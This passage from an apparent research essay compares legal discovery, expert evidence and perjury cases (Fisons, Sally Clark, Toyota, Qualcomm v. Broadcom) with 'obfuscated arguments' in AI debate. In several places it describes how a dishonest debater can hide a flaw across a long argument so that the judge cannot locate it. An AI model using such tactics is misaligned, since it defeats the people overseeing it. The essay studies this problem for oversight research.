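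The letter was in the files for Intal, a competing drug that Fisons also made. The company's manager of medical communications had collected material on the dangers of theophylline and used it to promote Intal as the alternative. When the plaintiffs asked for the Intal files, Fisons objected that they ran to millions of pages and that Intal had nothing to do with the case. One of its lawyers swore that answering the plaintiffs' broadest requests would mean assembling one to two million pages, most of them irrelevant. He also swore that he had picked out the documents reasonably related to their claims.

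In early 1990, more than three years after the request, an anonymous source sent the 1981 letter to the Pollocks' lawyer. The plaintiffs asked the court to punish Fisons. The official supervising discovery declined, but ordered the company to hand over all the theophylline documents they had requested. About 10,000 documents arrived the next day. They included a July 1985 memo in which the same manager described an "epidemic of theophylline toxicity" and called the recommended dosage a mistake. Fisons settled with the Pollocks for $6.9 million soon afterwards.

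The trial court refused sanctions too, partly because the evidence did not show that Fisons had misfiled the documents on purpose. The Washington Supreme Court reversed, holding that the plaintiffs did not have to prove intent and that the company's answers were misleading regardless of where it kept the documents. The court could not think of any request that would have produced the letter, except one that named the letter itself. Fisons never said that it had looked for the documents and failed to find them. It argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs should have asked more specifically and that good lawyering required the answers it gave.

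### Reading the pile

The test for lawsuits is whether any party knows where the flaw is and whether a search would find it in time. In Fisons, the company knew where the letters were. The plaintiffs could have read every page it gave them before 1990 without finding the letters, because they were not in those pages. Only the company's answer, or somebody inside the company, could have led the plaintiffs to the right files.

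The Sears case is less clear. If Sears told the truth about its index, nobody there knew which claims concerned burning nightwear, so for a while both sides were equally ignorant, as in an obfuscated argument. But a clerk could have found the relevant claims by reading each one once. Sears had also apparently not tried the quicker method of asking Russell Mills for its records. Russell Mills had manufactured the nightwear and agreed to cover Sears's losses, and Sears had obtained records of similar claims from its manufacturer in a separate case.

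The time such a search takes grows in proportion to the number of pages. At a minute a page, 50 North's 800,000 pages would take one person about 13,300 hours, or nearly seven working years. The work divides easily, so sixty people could finish it in under six weeks, and none of them would need to know what the others had read. 50 North pointed out that keyword searches might have been cheaper, and the judge asked for more information on costs before deciding how much 50 North owed.

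An obfuscated argument grows faster than a pile of documents. A company has to supply another 800,000 pages to double a pile of 800,000, but in the formal-logic example, adding one claim to the line under dispute doubles the full argument. Thirty such claims produce about a billion leaves, which would take one reader about 9,000 working years to check at one minute per leaf.

A bigger difference than size is whether readers can recognise the important item when they reach it. A lawyer who finds a memo about an epidemic of toxicity knows that it matters. A person who reaches the flawed step of an obfuscated argument may find it about as plausible as the steps around it and move on. Adding sixty lay judges to Barnes and Christiano's physics debates would not have made any of them better at recognising the flawed step.

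Even when the cost of a search is predictable, the person who needs it may be unable to afford it, like the child in *Kozlowski*. A court can then shift the cost to the side that made the search expensive, as happened with 50 North, or order the party that has the fact to produce it. Such orders depend on the subpoenas and penalties that courts use to back them up.

### A pattern that buyers cannot find

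Sometimes no amount of money would pay for the search. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) studies banks that pool many mortgages into a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and sell claims on the payments. The bank knows more than the buyer about which borrowers will default. Pooling is supposed to make this matter less, because the safest claims pay in full even if a fair number of borrowers stop paying.

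This protection works if the bank spreads the bad mortgages around. Suppose it holds four mortgages from each of twelve towns and puts them into twelve products, each containing four mortgages from different towns. The bank knows that a factory is about to close and that every borrower in three of the towns will default. Every other borrower will pay. Each product pays its buyers in full unless more than two of its mortgages default.

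There are twelve bad mortgages. If the bank puts one in each product, all twelve products pay. But it can put the bad mortgages from all three towns into the same four products. Each of those four then has three defaults and is worthless, while the other eight have none. The bank has sold the same 48 mortgages in both cases.

The pattern is visible in a graph with a dot for each town and each product, and a line between a town and a product whenever the product contains a mortgage from that town. The three bad towns and the four rigged products have all twelve possible lines between them. If the bank had assigned the mortgages at random, there would be about four. Mathematicians call a group of dots with so many lines between them a dense subgraph, and they call it planted when somebody has put it there deliberately.

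The buyer can see every line but does not know which towns are bad. He can still check whether each group of three towns is concentrated in a few products. With twelve towns, there are only 220 groups to check. If the portfolio doubles to twenty-four towns, six of them bad, there are 134,596 groups of six. With a thousand towns, fifty of them bad, there are about 10^85 groups of fifty, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

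A careful buyer would not need to try all 220 groups in the small example, because he would notice the same three towns appearing together. A bank with thousands of products can hide the bad mortgages better by slightly over-representing them in some products, just enough to push those products past the number of defaults they can absorb. Arora and colleagues base their result on a conjecture that no efficient method can distinguish a large portfolio rigged this way from one the bank assembled at random. If the conjecture is true, buyers cannot protect themselves even when the bank publishes the contents of every product.

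The problem also affects honest banks, which seem to have no direct way to prove that their products contain no trap. In some versions of the model, even a buyer who has lost money cannot prove that the bank tampered with the products. Honest and dishonest sellers look alike here, and checking at random is hopeless, much as in an obfuscated argument.

But the bank knows where the trap is. It chose the four products and the three towns, and if it showed its list to a court, anyone could confirm the trap by counting. It also could not have built the trap without that list. Arora and colleagues point out that a random assignment is extremely unlikely to produce a trap, so wherever there is one, somebody knew about it at some point. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the dishonest debater picks claims precisely because he cannot tell whether they are true.

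The factors of large numbers give the same contrast. Arora and colleagues imagine a seller who multiplies two large primes and writes the product into a contract whose payoff depends on its factors. No buyer can factor the product, but the seller knows the factors, and a court could order him to disclose them. In Barnes and Christiano's example about RSA-2048, neither debater knows the factors, so the same order would achieve nothing. Factoring is equally hard in both cases, so difficulty alone doesn't show whether a problem is an obfuscated argument.

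Real disputes over such products have tended to depend on what the seller knew. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had chosen particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus with the help of an investor who was betting against the housing market. Two banks that bought parts of it without knowing how Goldman had selected the mortgages lost almost a billion dollars within months. To test an allegation like that, investigators need to find out who chose the mortgages and why, which they can learn from emails and witnesses without solving the dense subgraph problem.

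A bank that kept no records and whose staff all lied might still get away with planting bad assets in its products. Arora and colleagues suggest designing the products so that the seller gains little by doing this, a remedy that does not depend on anybody's honesty. They show that such a design is possible in their simple setting.

### Whether the same confusion calls for the same remedy

A natural objection is that none of this matters to the fact-finder. A juror given two million pages and a juror given a thousand-step argument are both lost, and both suspect that something is wrong somewhere. If courts have learned to help the first juror, the same measures might help the second.

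These measures would not help with the restaurant plan. The promoter could number his three hundred estimates, sort them by subject and label each one with the question it answers. That would satisfy Rule 34, but the adviser would be no closer to finding the bad estimates. Even if the investor threatened to drop the deal unless the promoter pointed them out, he could not do it, because he does not know which they are. Measures that deal with documents work by reducing the work of reading or by forcing the holder to disclose what he knows, and the adviser has already read everything the promoter has.

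Barnes and Christiano's rules against dodging questions and shifting meanings worked for a similar reason. In both cases, the debater was avoiding a commitment he could have made. The same rules did not help against obfuscated arguments, though a judge might have found all three equally confusing.

Some measures, such as a limit on length, may help with both problems. A limit reduces the reading needed to find a hidden fact and leaves less room to spread a flaw across an argument, provided that the truth fits within the limit.

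The objection is right that a fact-finder often cannot tell which problem she has. Sears told the court "We cannot find it," and an honest debater says the same about the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Judge Julian had no evidence that Sears's claim of impossibility was true. He looked instead at what the company had done, including its failure to ask the manufacturer, and he could hold Sears responsible because it had built the index itself. But a hydrologist who cannot find the mistake in her own report may have hidden nothing and looked everywhere.

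## Long expert arguments that contain an error nobody hid

An expert report can be long, honest and wrong, and such a report is the closest thing in court to an obfuscated argument. Suppose the chemical plant opened fifteen years ago, and the company's hydrologist is working out whether its solvent has had time to reach the homeowner's well, two miles away. He estimates how readily water passes through the gravel (50 metres a day), how steeply the water table slopes (0.002) and how much of the ground is open space between the stones (a quarter). He multiplies the gravel figure by the slope and divides by the open space to get the speed of the water, 0.4 metres a day. At that speed the solvent would take 22 years to reach the well, so he concludes that the company cannot be responsible. But if water passes through the gravel twice as readily as he estimated, the solvent would take only 11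 years and could already have reached the well.

A full report may contain dozens of such estimates, many of them based on earlier ones, and the hydrologist may not know that one is wrong. The jurors lack the expertise to tell him. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* calls this the fundamental paradox of expert evidence: the people who must evaluate the experts know less about the subject than the experts do.

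The restaurant promoter picked estimates because nobody could settle them, but the hydrologist did not, so his report should be easier to attack. The homeowner's hydrologist can change each figure in turn, see which ones affect the answer, and spend her time on those. That helps less if fifty figures all matter, or if the error is something he left out, such as a buried river channel that carries water much faster than the gravel around it.

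### Who finds the error

The homeowner's hydrologist might drill a test hole, show that the gravel figure should be 100, and explain this clearly enough for the jury to follow. AI debate is supposed to work this way.

She might also find the flaw but fail to explain it to the jurors, who see two specialists arguing about a number and choose the one who seems more trustworthy. In that case, she has done everything an honest debater can do to find the mistake, and the failure is in communicating it to the jury.

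Or she might be sure from long experience that the solvent has reached the well, but go through the whole report and still be unable to say which estimate is bad. Only this case resembles an obfuscated argument. The match is still incomplete, because the company's hydrologist believes his own report, whereas a dishonest debater knows his conclusion is false.

Errors that nobody finds are hard to study because court judgments only describe expert mistakes that somebody found. We can therefore infer little about how common undetected errors are from the shortage of known examples. Unless somebody tests the expert's method on cases with known answers, researchers can at best look for lawsuits in which one side had good reason to think the expert's conclusion was false but could not say where the argument went wrong.

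### One in 73 million

On 9 November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996 at eleven weeks, and Harry in January 1998 at eight weeks. The prosecution relied mainly on medical evidence of injuries, but its most famous evidence was the testimony of Sir Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, that the chance of two babies in a family like the Clarks dying of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) was about 1 in 73 million.

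The statistician Philip Dawid explained where the number came from in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for Clark's appeal. A study of about 470,000 births had estimated how often SIDS occurred in families with none of three risk factors, one of which was a smoker in the household. The estimate was 0.117 deaths per thousand births, or 1 in 8,543. The Clarks had none of the risk factors. Multiplying 8,543 by itself gives 72,982,849, or roughly 73 million.

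The chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Squaring 1 in 8,543 is therefore correct only if a SIDS death is no more or less likely in a family that has already had one. Dawid thought this a very extreme assumption. Brothers share genes and a home, and if either contributed to one death, it probably endangers the other child too.

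The mathematics magazine Plus estimated that the risk to a second baby was roughly 1 in 100. If we keep the 1 in 8,543 for the first baby, the chance of two deaths becomes about 1 in 850,000, which is about 85 times Meadow's figure. The magazine also used a higher rate of 1 in 1,303 for the first death, which gave about 1 in 130,000.

The defence found the mistake before the verdict. One of its experts, Professor Berry, disputed the figure and warned against simply multiplying the two risks, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Clark* (2003). The trial judge also tried to play the number down, but the jury convicted by ten votes to two. The appeal judges suspected that the figure still had a major effect, helped by Meadow's comparison with backing long-odds winners of the Grand National year after year.

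Meadow seems not to have known that his argument contained an error. In 2006 a High Court judge overturned a finding of serious professional misconduct against him and described his evidence as "honest, albeit mistaken", as Roberts (2006) reported in *Disgraced Meadow reinstated by judge*. But his opponent knew where the error was and could state it in a sentence, and a fact-finder needed only school mathematics to check the argument's two steps.

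### Why the first appeal failed

Clark's lawyers made the statistics central to her first appeal. In October 2000 Lord Justice Henry agreed that the trial judge should have dismissed the figure as a "distraction", The Independent reported. The court still upheld the convictions. It accepted that the trial judge had made an error over the rarity of such deaths but thought the other evidence against Clark overwhelming, according to the summary in LCCSA's *R v Sally Clark* (2000).

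In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green complained that the judges, though they recognised flaws in the calculation, still took it to establish the broad point that double SIDS is rare. He answered that double murder may be rarer still. He was also concerned that the court had relied on written submissions about the statistics instead of examining the experts.

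Dawid made the same point by applying Meadow's method to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, the authorities later classified 14 as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders in one family. The reasoning that ruled out SIDS would therefore rule out murder even more firmly. Taken at face value, this figure and Meadow's make double SIDS about 29 times as likely as double murder, before considering the medical evidence. Dawid wanted the court to see that an improbable explanation can still be the best one when every alternative is improbable too. He did not recommend using either number.

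He then used invented figures to show how to add the medical evidence. Suppose double SIDS is three times as likely as double murder in families like this one, and the medical signs are five times as likely to appear after murder as after SIDS. The odds are then five to three in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%, which is far from certainty. A court that accepted the criticism of the squaring could still miss this, and the first appeal court apparently did. An expert who has found one error may therefore have to explain a second before the first makes any difference.

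### The laboratory results

Clark's second appeal succeeded mainly for another reason. Dr Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined Harry's body, had sent samples for microbiological testing. The hospital found the results so unusual that it sent the samples to two other laboratories. In March 1998 a consultant microbiologist wrote to Williams that the organism found probably did not contribute to the death, although a contaminant would not usually have spread so widely.

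Williams mentioned none of this in his three statements for the trial. The prosecution's lawyers, the defence and the defence's experts did not know about the results. The jurors asked, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" The prosecutor gave the answer as he understood it and called Williams back to confirm it. Williams said that some of the blood would have gone for viral studies, but he did not mention the bacteria.

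After the first appeal, Clark's husband and others kept looking for evidence against the convictions, and the laboratory records were eventually found. New experts thought that Harry might have died of an infection. In January 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions, because a jury that doubted that Harry was murdered could not safely rely on his death to conclude that Christopher had died unnaturally. The court added that the statistics alone would probably have been enough to quash the convictions if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

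The bacteriology results were a hidden fact, though an untypical one, because the person who knew them was a witness and the party that called him was as ignorant of them as its opponent. The judges decided that he had not concealed them deliberately. He honestly thought both boys had died unnaturally and that he could discount the tests. In a statement for the appeal, he explained that he did not mention extra results unless they were relevant to the cause of death. The judges called this wholly unacceptable, since other doctors could then never decide for themselves. Even so, anyone who had known to ask him about the results could have had the answer at once.

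So the defence at this trial had found the error but didn't know about the missing results, and their absence made the error harder to correct. The judges in 2000 dismissed the appeal because they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming. The judges in 2003 said that the absence of the results had misled the earlier judges about the strength of that evidence, just as it had misled the jury.

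The 2003 court also reviewed seven similarities between the deaths that the prosecution had called too many for coincidence. It saw no real significance in five of them. For instance, both babies had died in their first weeks of life, but that is when babies are most vulnerable. Anyone who checked the list one item at a time could have found these weaknesses without a specialist's help.

The case came closest to an obfuscated argument in the second appeal. Professor Morris thought infection might have killed Harry, and Dr Klein disagreed. The judges found them equally impressive and said they would have struggled to choose between them, but they only had to decide whether Morris might have persuaded a jury. Even so, Morris and Klein were arguing about a cause of death that science had not settled, so neither was in the position of a debater who knows the answer and cannot find the flaw in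 the other side's case.

### When the expert explains the flaw and the jury is not helped

Clark's jury convicted her after hearing Berry's objection, but we can't tell whether the jurors misunderstood him or believed the medical evidence. Psychologists can separate these possibilities by giving groups of mock jurors the same trial with either sound or flawed research.

The US Supreme Court prompted much of this work with its 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence, and expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from bad science that got through. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent most of her career testing whether they do, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

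In 1999 Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert gave mock jurors a case about a hostile workplace. An expert relied on research that either had or lacked construct validity, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure. Jurors were no better at recognising the poor research when a lawyer who understood the science cross-examined the expert.

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested opposing experts as a safeguard against flawed testimony. Members of the public read a transcript of a criminal trial, and the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony varied between versions. Some participants read no reply to that testimony, some read a standard reply from a prosecution expert, and others read a prosecution expert's reply that addressed the defence expert's methods. Either reply increased guilty verdicts, by about as much when the defence expert's research was sound as when it was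 flawed. The reply about methods therefore failed as a safeguard, since it should have hurt the flawed testimony and left the sound testimony mostly intact. Instead, participants had become suspicious of experts in general.

One explanation, from Kovera's research summary *Expert Evidence*, is that when experts disagree, jurors tend to see them as hired guns or conclude that scientists have not made up their minds. Jurors can reach either conclusion without examining what the experts said about the study.

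Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in three further studies, which included mock trials for sexual harassment and murder. She also tested several ways to improve the opposing expert's testimony and thought they might help but needed more research.

Judges and lawyers did not do much better. In a study from 2000, judges read about research that a psychologist planned to present in a sexual harassment case. Some versions lacked a control group, let a second factor vary along with the one under study, or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence the results. None of these flaws affected whether judges would let the expert testify. When Kovera, Russano and McAuliff showed lawyers the same material in 2002, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the quality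 of the research. The lawyers criticised the design of the good study as often as the designs of the bad ones.

That last result resembles a problem in obfuscated debates. When lawyers raise an objection equally often against sound and flawed research, it doesn't help the judge tell which kind she is looking at, just as "there must be a mistake somewhere" is equally available to an honest debater and a bluffing one. The difference is that a lawyer with scientific help could have found the flaws and objected to them specifically.

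Chorn and Kovera found the same pattern in 2019 with different material. In their study, a psychologist had measured a student's intelligence with a test that was either reliable, meaning it gave consistent results, or unreliable. Judges were likely to admit the evidence in both cases, and cross-examination did not help mock jurors recognise the unreliable test.

Two experiments from 2015 are exceptions. Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group. Jones and Kovera found that an opposing expert could help if she used a visual demonstration to show jurors how each flaw undermined the conclusion. An earlier study found that jurors who enjoy mental effort were better than others at understanding why a missing control group matters. These results suggest that jurors can use a criticism when somebody shows them, step by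 step, why it matters, and that some flaws are easier to teach than others. Kovera and her collaborators did nearly all of this research, so independent replications would be valuable.

None of these experiments tested an obfuscated argument, because the researchers had planted the flaws and knew where they were. According to Kovera's summary, opposing experts also identify such flaws when asked to testify against the research. The failure came at the last step, when the expert had to pass that knowledge on to the jury.

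The results still give little reason to hope that courts can solve obfuscation. If jurors often cannot use a precise criticism of a single study, they are unlikely to do better with an expert who can only report that something is wrong somewhere in eight hundred pages. In AI debate, better judges or clearer explanations could solve the difficulty that Kovera measured, but a debater would still not know which step of an obfuscated argument to explain.

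### Toyota's throttle software

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped down the off-ramp and crashed. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, and the plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

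NASA engineers had already searched that software for a fault before the 2013 trial. The government had asked them to find out whether Toyota's electronics could make a car accelerate without the driver's intention. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes ten months of work with unrestricted access to the source code. The team looked for a malfunction that would open the throttle by itself, keep the engine running normally, and leave no error code. They found nothing in more than 280,000 lines of code that could cause one.

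The engineers concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. They also wrote that no realistic amount of testing could prove such a complicated system free of errors, and that the lack of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". Among other things, their study left out faults related to timing margins and the processes for managing and validating hazards during design.

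Ordinary testing could not settle the matter because the reported events were too rare. By NASA's figures, drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Toyota told NASA that it had tested whole systems over 35 million miles between 2005 and 2010. If every reported event had been an electronic fault, and owners had reported every event, that much testing would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing one.

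Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, was less careful. IEEE Spectrum, in *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, quotes him as announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." He treated a failure to find a fault as proof that there was none. The dishonest side in an obfuscated debate wants the judge to make the same inference, although LaHood had no reason to think he was misleading anybody.

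### What the plaintiffs' expert found

The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines. In an account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he describes leading seven engineers who began reading the code in a secure room in Maryland in January 2012. His April 2013 report was more than 800 pages long.

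The Camry's software divided its work among 24 tasks that were all supposed to keep running. Barr argued that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop one task while the rest continued. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, he and Philip Koopman, another of the plaintiffs' experts, told the jury about possible "task deaths" that would also disable the car's fail-safes. If a task that managed the throttle stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the software meant to detect the failure might have stopped too.

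News reports differ on how strong a claim he made. *Embedded Expert* (2013) reported that he told the court the crash was caused by a systematic software malfunction and that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal. The Los Angeles Times, in *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), reported that he testified that multiple problems with the software could have caused the car to accelerate. These accounts are compatible, because an expert can be confident that the software failed without knowing which of its defects was responsible that day.

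The published accounts of the trial do not show anyone tracing the crash to a particular fault. The car could have provided little evidence of one. NASA noted that the event data recorder in the 2005 Camry stored no data from before a crash, and the malfunction NASA's engineers had searched for would by definition have left no error code.

The jury also had skid marks to consider. Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said Toyota could not explain them away because they showed that Bookout had been braking. A juror could use the skid marks to reject Toyota's account of the pedal without understanding anything about memory corruption, but could not use them to identify which line of code had failed.

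In October 2013 the jury found that electronic defects had caused the car to accelerate and awarded $3 million in compensation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others, which allowed the jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before they decided on those damages. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* for Bookout's own claims had separate sections for product liability, deceit, damages and punitive damages.

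Barr's argument may not have decided the case. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials in which nobody alleged the software defect he described, but those cases had different drivers and different physical evidence. Esdale talked to a dozen jurors afterwards and got the impression that they wanted to punish the company for its conduct and what he called a cover-up. He had just won the case and may have heard what he hoped to hear. If he was right, Toyota's behaviour may have mattered as much to the jurors as the technical argument.

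### How close the Toyota case comes

Toyota's defence resembled an obfuscated argument in structure. It depended on a huge amount of code, a single serious fault could defeat it, and the plaintiffs believed such a fault existed but could not identify the one that had caused the crash. As far as the evidence shows, nobody at Toyota could identify it either.

But only part of the plaintiffs' difficulty came from the length of the argument. To defeat the claim that the software could not fail dangerously, Barr needed one convincing way it could, and he offered several. If he was right, a long enough search did find flaws that NASA had missed in ten months, so more checking would catch mistakes of this kind. To show which flaw had caused the crash, he needed a record that the car had never made, and more time with the source code would not have supplied it. That evidence was missing, whereas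 in an obfuscated argument the debaters have every step in front of them and still cannot tell which one is false.

Nobody knows that Toyota's conclusion was false, either. Barnes could be certain about her water pipes because she had an independent proof that her argument was wrong. In the Toyota case, the verdict is the only official answer, and Toyota could say that the real obfuscated argument was the 800-page report against it. If the driver pressed the wrong pedal, Barr's conclusion was false and Toyota's experts failed to convince the jury of where his reasoning went wrong. Each side probably believed its own case, as the company's hydrologist does.

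Another difference is that neither side could have lengthened its case as easily as a debater who doubles an argument by adding one more uncertain claim. Toyota did not write its throttle software to win a lawsuit, and Barr's report took seven engineers more than a year.

The case is therefore a partial match at best. The jury sided with critics who said the system had a fault but could not say which fault had caused the harm, something the investor in the restaurant example could not do with any confidence. The jury was right if the software failed. We can't tell from the verdict whether the same jury would have rejected an equally confident expert who was wrong.

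## Subpoenas, sworn testimony and perjury penalties

The homeowner's lawyers can check the claims of the company's hydrologist. They can get his data and the records of the laboratory that tested the water, and they can question him for a day under oath, when lying is a crime. The investor in the restaurant example does not have these powers over the promoter. With them, he could learn everything the promoter knows, but not which estimates are wrong, because the promoter does not know that himself.

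### What each side can demand

In a US federal case, each side can request documents from the other and can normally ask up to 25 written questions, which the other side must answer under oath. A lawyer signs the response to a document request, certifying that she made a reasonable inquiry.

These requests bind only the parties. To get evidence from anyone else, a lawyer uses a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or appear for questioning. A judge can hold in contempt anyone who ignores it. The homeowner might subpoena the laboratory, a retired plant manager, or the haulage firm that took away the waste.

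In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial, usually for no more than seven hours. A company cannot testify itself, so Rule 30(b)(6) requires it to choose someone to testify for it and to brief that person on the information the company has. Otherwise, each employee could say that someone else knows the answer.

Experts have to disclose more than other witnesses. The hydrologist's report must include all his opinions, his reasons, the data he considered, his fee, and the cases in which he has testified over the past four years. The rules protect his drafts and most of his messages to the company's lawyers from disclosure, but the homeowner's lawyers can still ask him whether he tried other figures for the gravel.

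A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested something similar for AI debate. Each debater would write out a full argument in language the judge can follow, and the other could then quote any passage that lacked support. Someone replied that this works, and that a real debate would probably look much like it, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The hydrologist's report is short enough, but an argument that doubles in length with every split soon becomes too long.

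A party that withholds what it should have disclosed may have to pay the other side's costs, lose the right to use the evidence, or lose the case, as Sears did over its index of complaints.

### The question Broadcom asked at trial

In October 2005 the chip maker Qualcomm sued its competitor Broadcom for infringing two patents. Broadcom's products used H.264, a video compression standard that an industry group, the Joint Video Team, had published in May 2003. Companies that helped write the standard had to disclose any patents that might be needed to use it and license them free or on reasonable terms. If Qualcomm had taken part in 2002 or early 2003, it could not sue.

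The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008) recounts how Broadcom used most of its powers to investigate Qualcomm's participation. Broadcom requested every document on the subject, and Qualcomm agreed to produce any that a reasonable search found. In answer to written questions, Qualcomm said its first meeting was in December 2003. Broadcom then asked to depose the person who knew most about the subject. Qualcomm's first choice, Christine Irvine, testified falsely that the company had never been involved. Its second, Scott Ludwin, testified falsely that it had joined only in late 2003. Qualcomm had not searched either witness's computer, although Irvine had sent or received many of the emails that later came out.

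Broadcom's only clue was a mailing list from December 2002 that included the address of a Qualcomm engineer, Viji Raveendran. In January 2007, during the trial, she and one of Qualcomm's lawyers searched her laptop for the name of the list and found 21 emails. The legal team decided not to hand them over. Four days later another Qualcomm lawyer, who apparently hadn't heard about the emails, told the judge there was no evidence that anybody had sent an email to that list.

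When Raveendran testified, Qualcomm's lawyer asked only whether she had "any knowledge of having read" emails from the list. Broadcom's lawyer then got her to admit that she had received some. Qualcomm produced the 21 emails over lunch, and two days later the jury found that Broadcom had not infringed the patents.

According to the trial judge's order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2007), Broadcom had no confirmation that such records might exist until that cross-examination, and Qualcomm kept denying and refusing for more than three months afterwards. By the end of June, Qualcomm had searched the email of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents that Broadcom had requested. It had previously produced 1.2 million marginally relevant pages. Qualcomm had to pay about $8.5 million towards Broadcom's costs, and the trial judge ruled that it could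 no longer enforce the patents. An appeal court later limited that ruling to products that use the standard.

Compulsion barely worked in this case. Two depositions had produced false answers. Qualcomm had agreed to hand over the documents, so Broadcom had not asked the judge to order it to, and this limited the penalties available against Qualcomm's lawyers. Judge Barbara Major at first punished six of them anyway. After fifteen months of further inquiry she changed her mind, explaining in the *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010) that Qualcomm's employees had misled them. One lawyer's counsel counted 31 occasions on which fifteen employees had assured the lawyers that Qualcomm had not, or probably had not, taken part. Raveendran had exchanged about 118 emails with Qualcomm's consultant on the project, but had sworn that she did not know whether a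 consultant had attended the meetings.

Asking outsiders would not have helped much either. Five of them, including the chairman of the Joint Video Team and a Broadcom employee, also believed that Qualcomm had not been involved.

Even so, the emails were on Qualcomm's computers the whole time, a search for a few obvious terms found them, and anyone who read them could understand them. The promoter, by contrast, has no folder of estimates he knows to be wrong for a search to find.

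### What counts as perjury

The threat of prison is supposed to make sworn answers more reliable than Irvine's and Ludwin's were. The United States Code's chapter on *Perjury* (2024) sets out two main offences. Under section 1621, a witness commits perjury by wilfully stating under oath something that matters to the case and that he "does not believe to be true". Section 1623 covers knowingly false statements in court proceedings. Either offence normally carries up to five years in prison. Section 1621, the older of the two, has a traditional two-witness requirement. Section 1623 dropped that requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Congress's research staff.

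Both offences depend on the witness's state of mind. Courts generally follow *United States v. Dunnigan*, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2007), which requires that the witness intend to give false testimony. False testimony that results from confusion, mistake or faulty memory does not qualify. A hydrologist who misreads a map and swears to the wrong slope has not committed perjury.

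A witness who misleads people with true statements hasn't committed perjury either. Samuel Bronston's film company went bankrupt in the 1960s, and he was under oath at a 1966 hearing when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no, which was true by then. The lawyer asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn more than $180,000 from it.

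A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the perjury statute does not cover a true answer that merely implies something false, even if the witness meant to deceive. He thought the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had answered a different question and asked again. But he doubted that a man who had entered a shop fifty times could truthfully say "five" when asked how many times he had entered.

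The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for prosecutors, accordingly focuses on whether the witness believed his answer rather than whether he meant to mislead. Burger's remedy for a misleading answer was one more question, and Broadcom's lawyer had much the same remedy when Raveendran's own side asked her only about reading emails. With an obfuscated argument, however many questions the lawyer asks, the witness cannot tell her which step is wrong.

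Perjury law mostly does not reach expert opinions because a person can sincerely hold a mistaken one. If the company's hydrologist believes the solvent needs 22 years to reach the well, he does not commit perjury by swearing that this is his opinion, even if the real figure is 11. A prosecutor would have to prove that he did not believe it, which usually requires a confession or an incriminating email. A promoter who swears that ninety people will come on a Friday, but thinks the chance is no better than even, has arguably sworn to something he does not believe. If he swears only that ninety is his estimate, a prosecutor has very little basis for a charge.

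Perjury penalties don't apply to lawyers' arguments because lawyers do not make them under oath. A broader federal statute punishes false statements to the government, sworn or unsworn, but exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in a lawsuit. Judges and professional bodies discipline lawyers who lie to a court.

Suppose the plant manager swears in a deposition that he never saw the groundwater test, and swears at trial that he read it the week it arrived. Under one provision of section 1623, prosecutors can charge him without specifying which statement is false, because they cannot both be true. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in a similar position. When her opponent asserts A and that A implies the false claim F, she knows that one of the two statements is false, but not which.

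However, anybody who reads the manager's two statements can see that they contradict each other. The debater's statements are consistent with each other and conflict only with the fact that F is false, and the judge is still trying to decide whether F is false. The manager also has a defence if he believed each statement when he made it.

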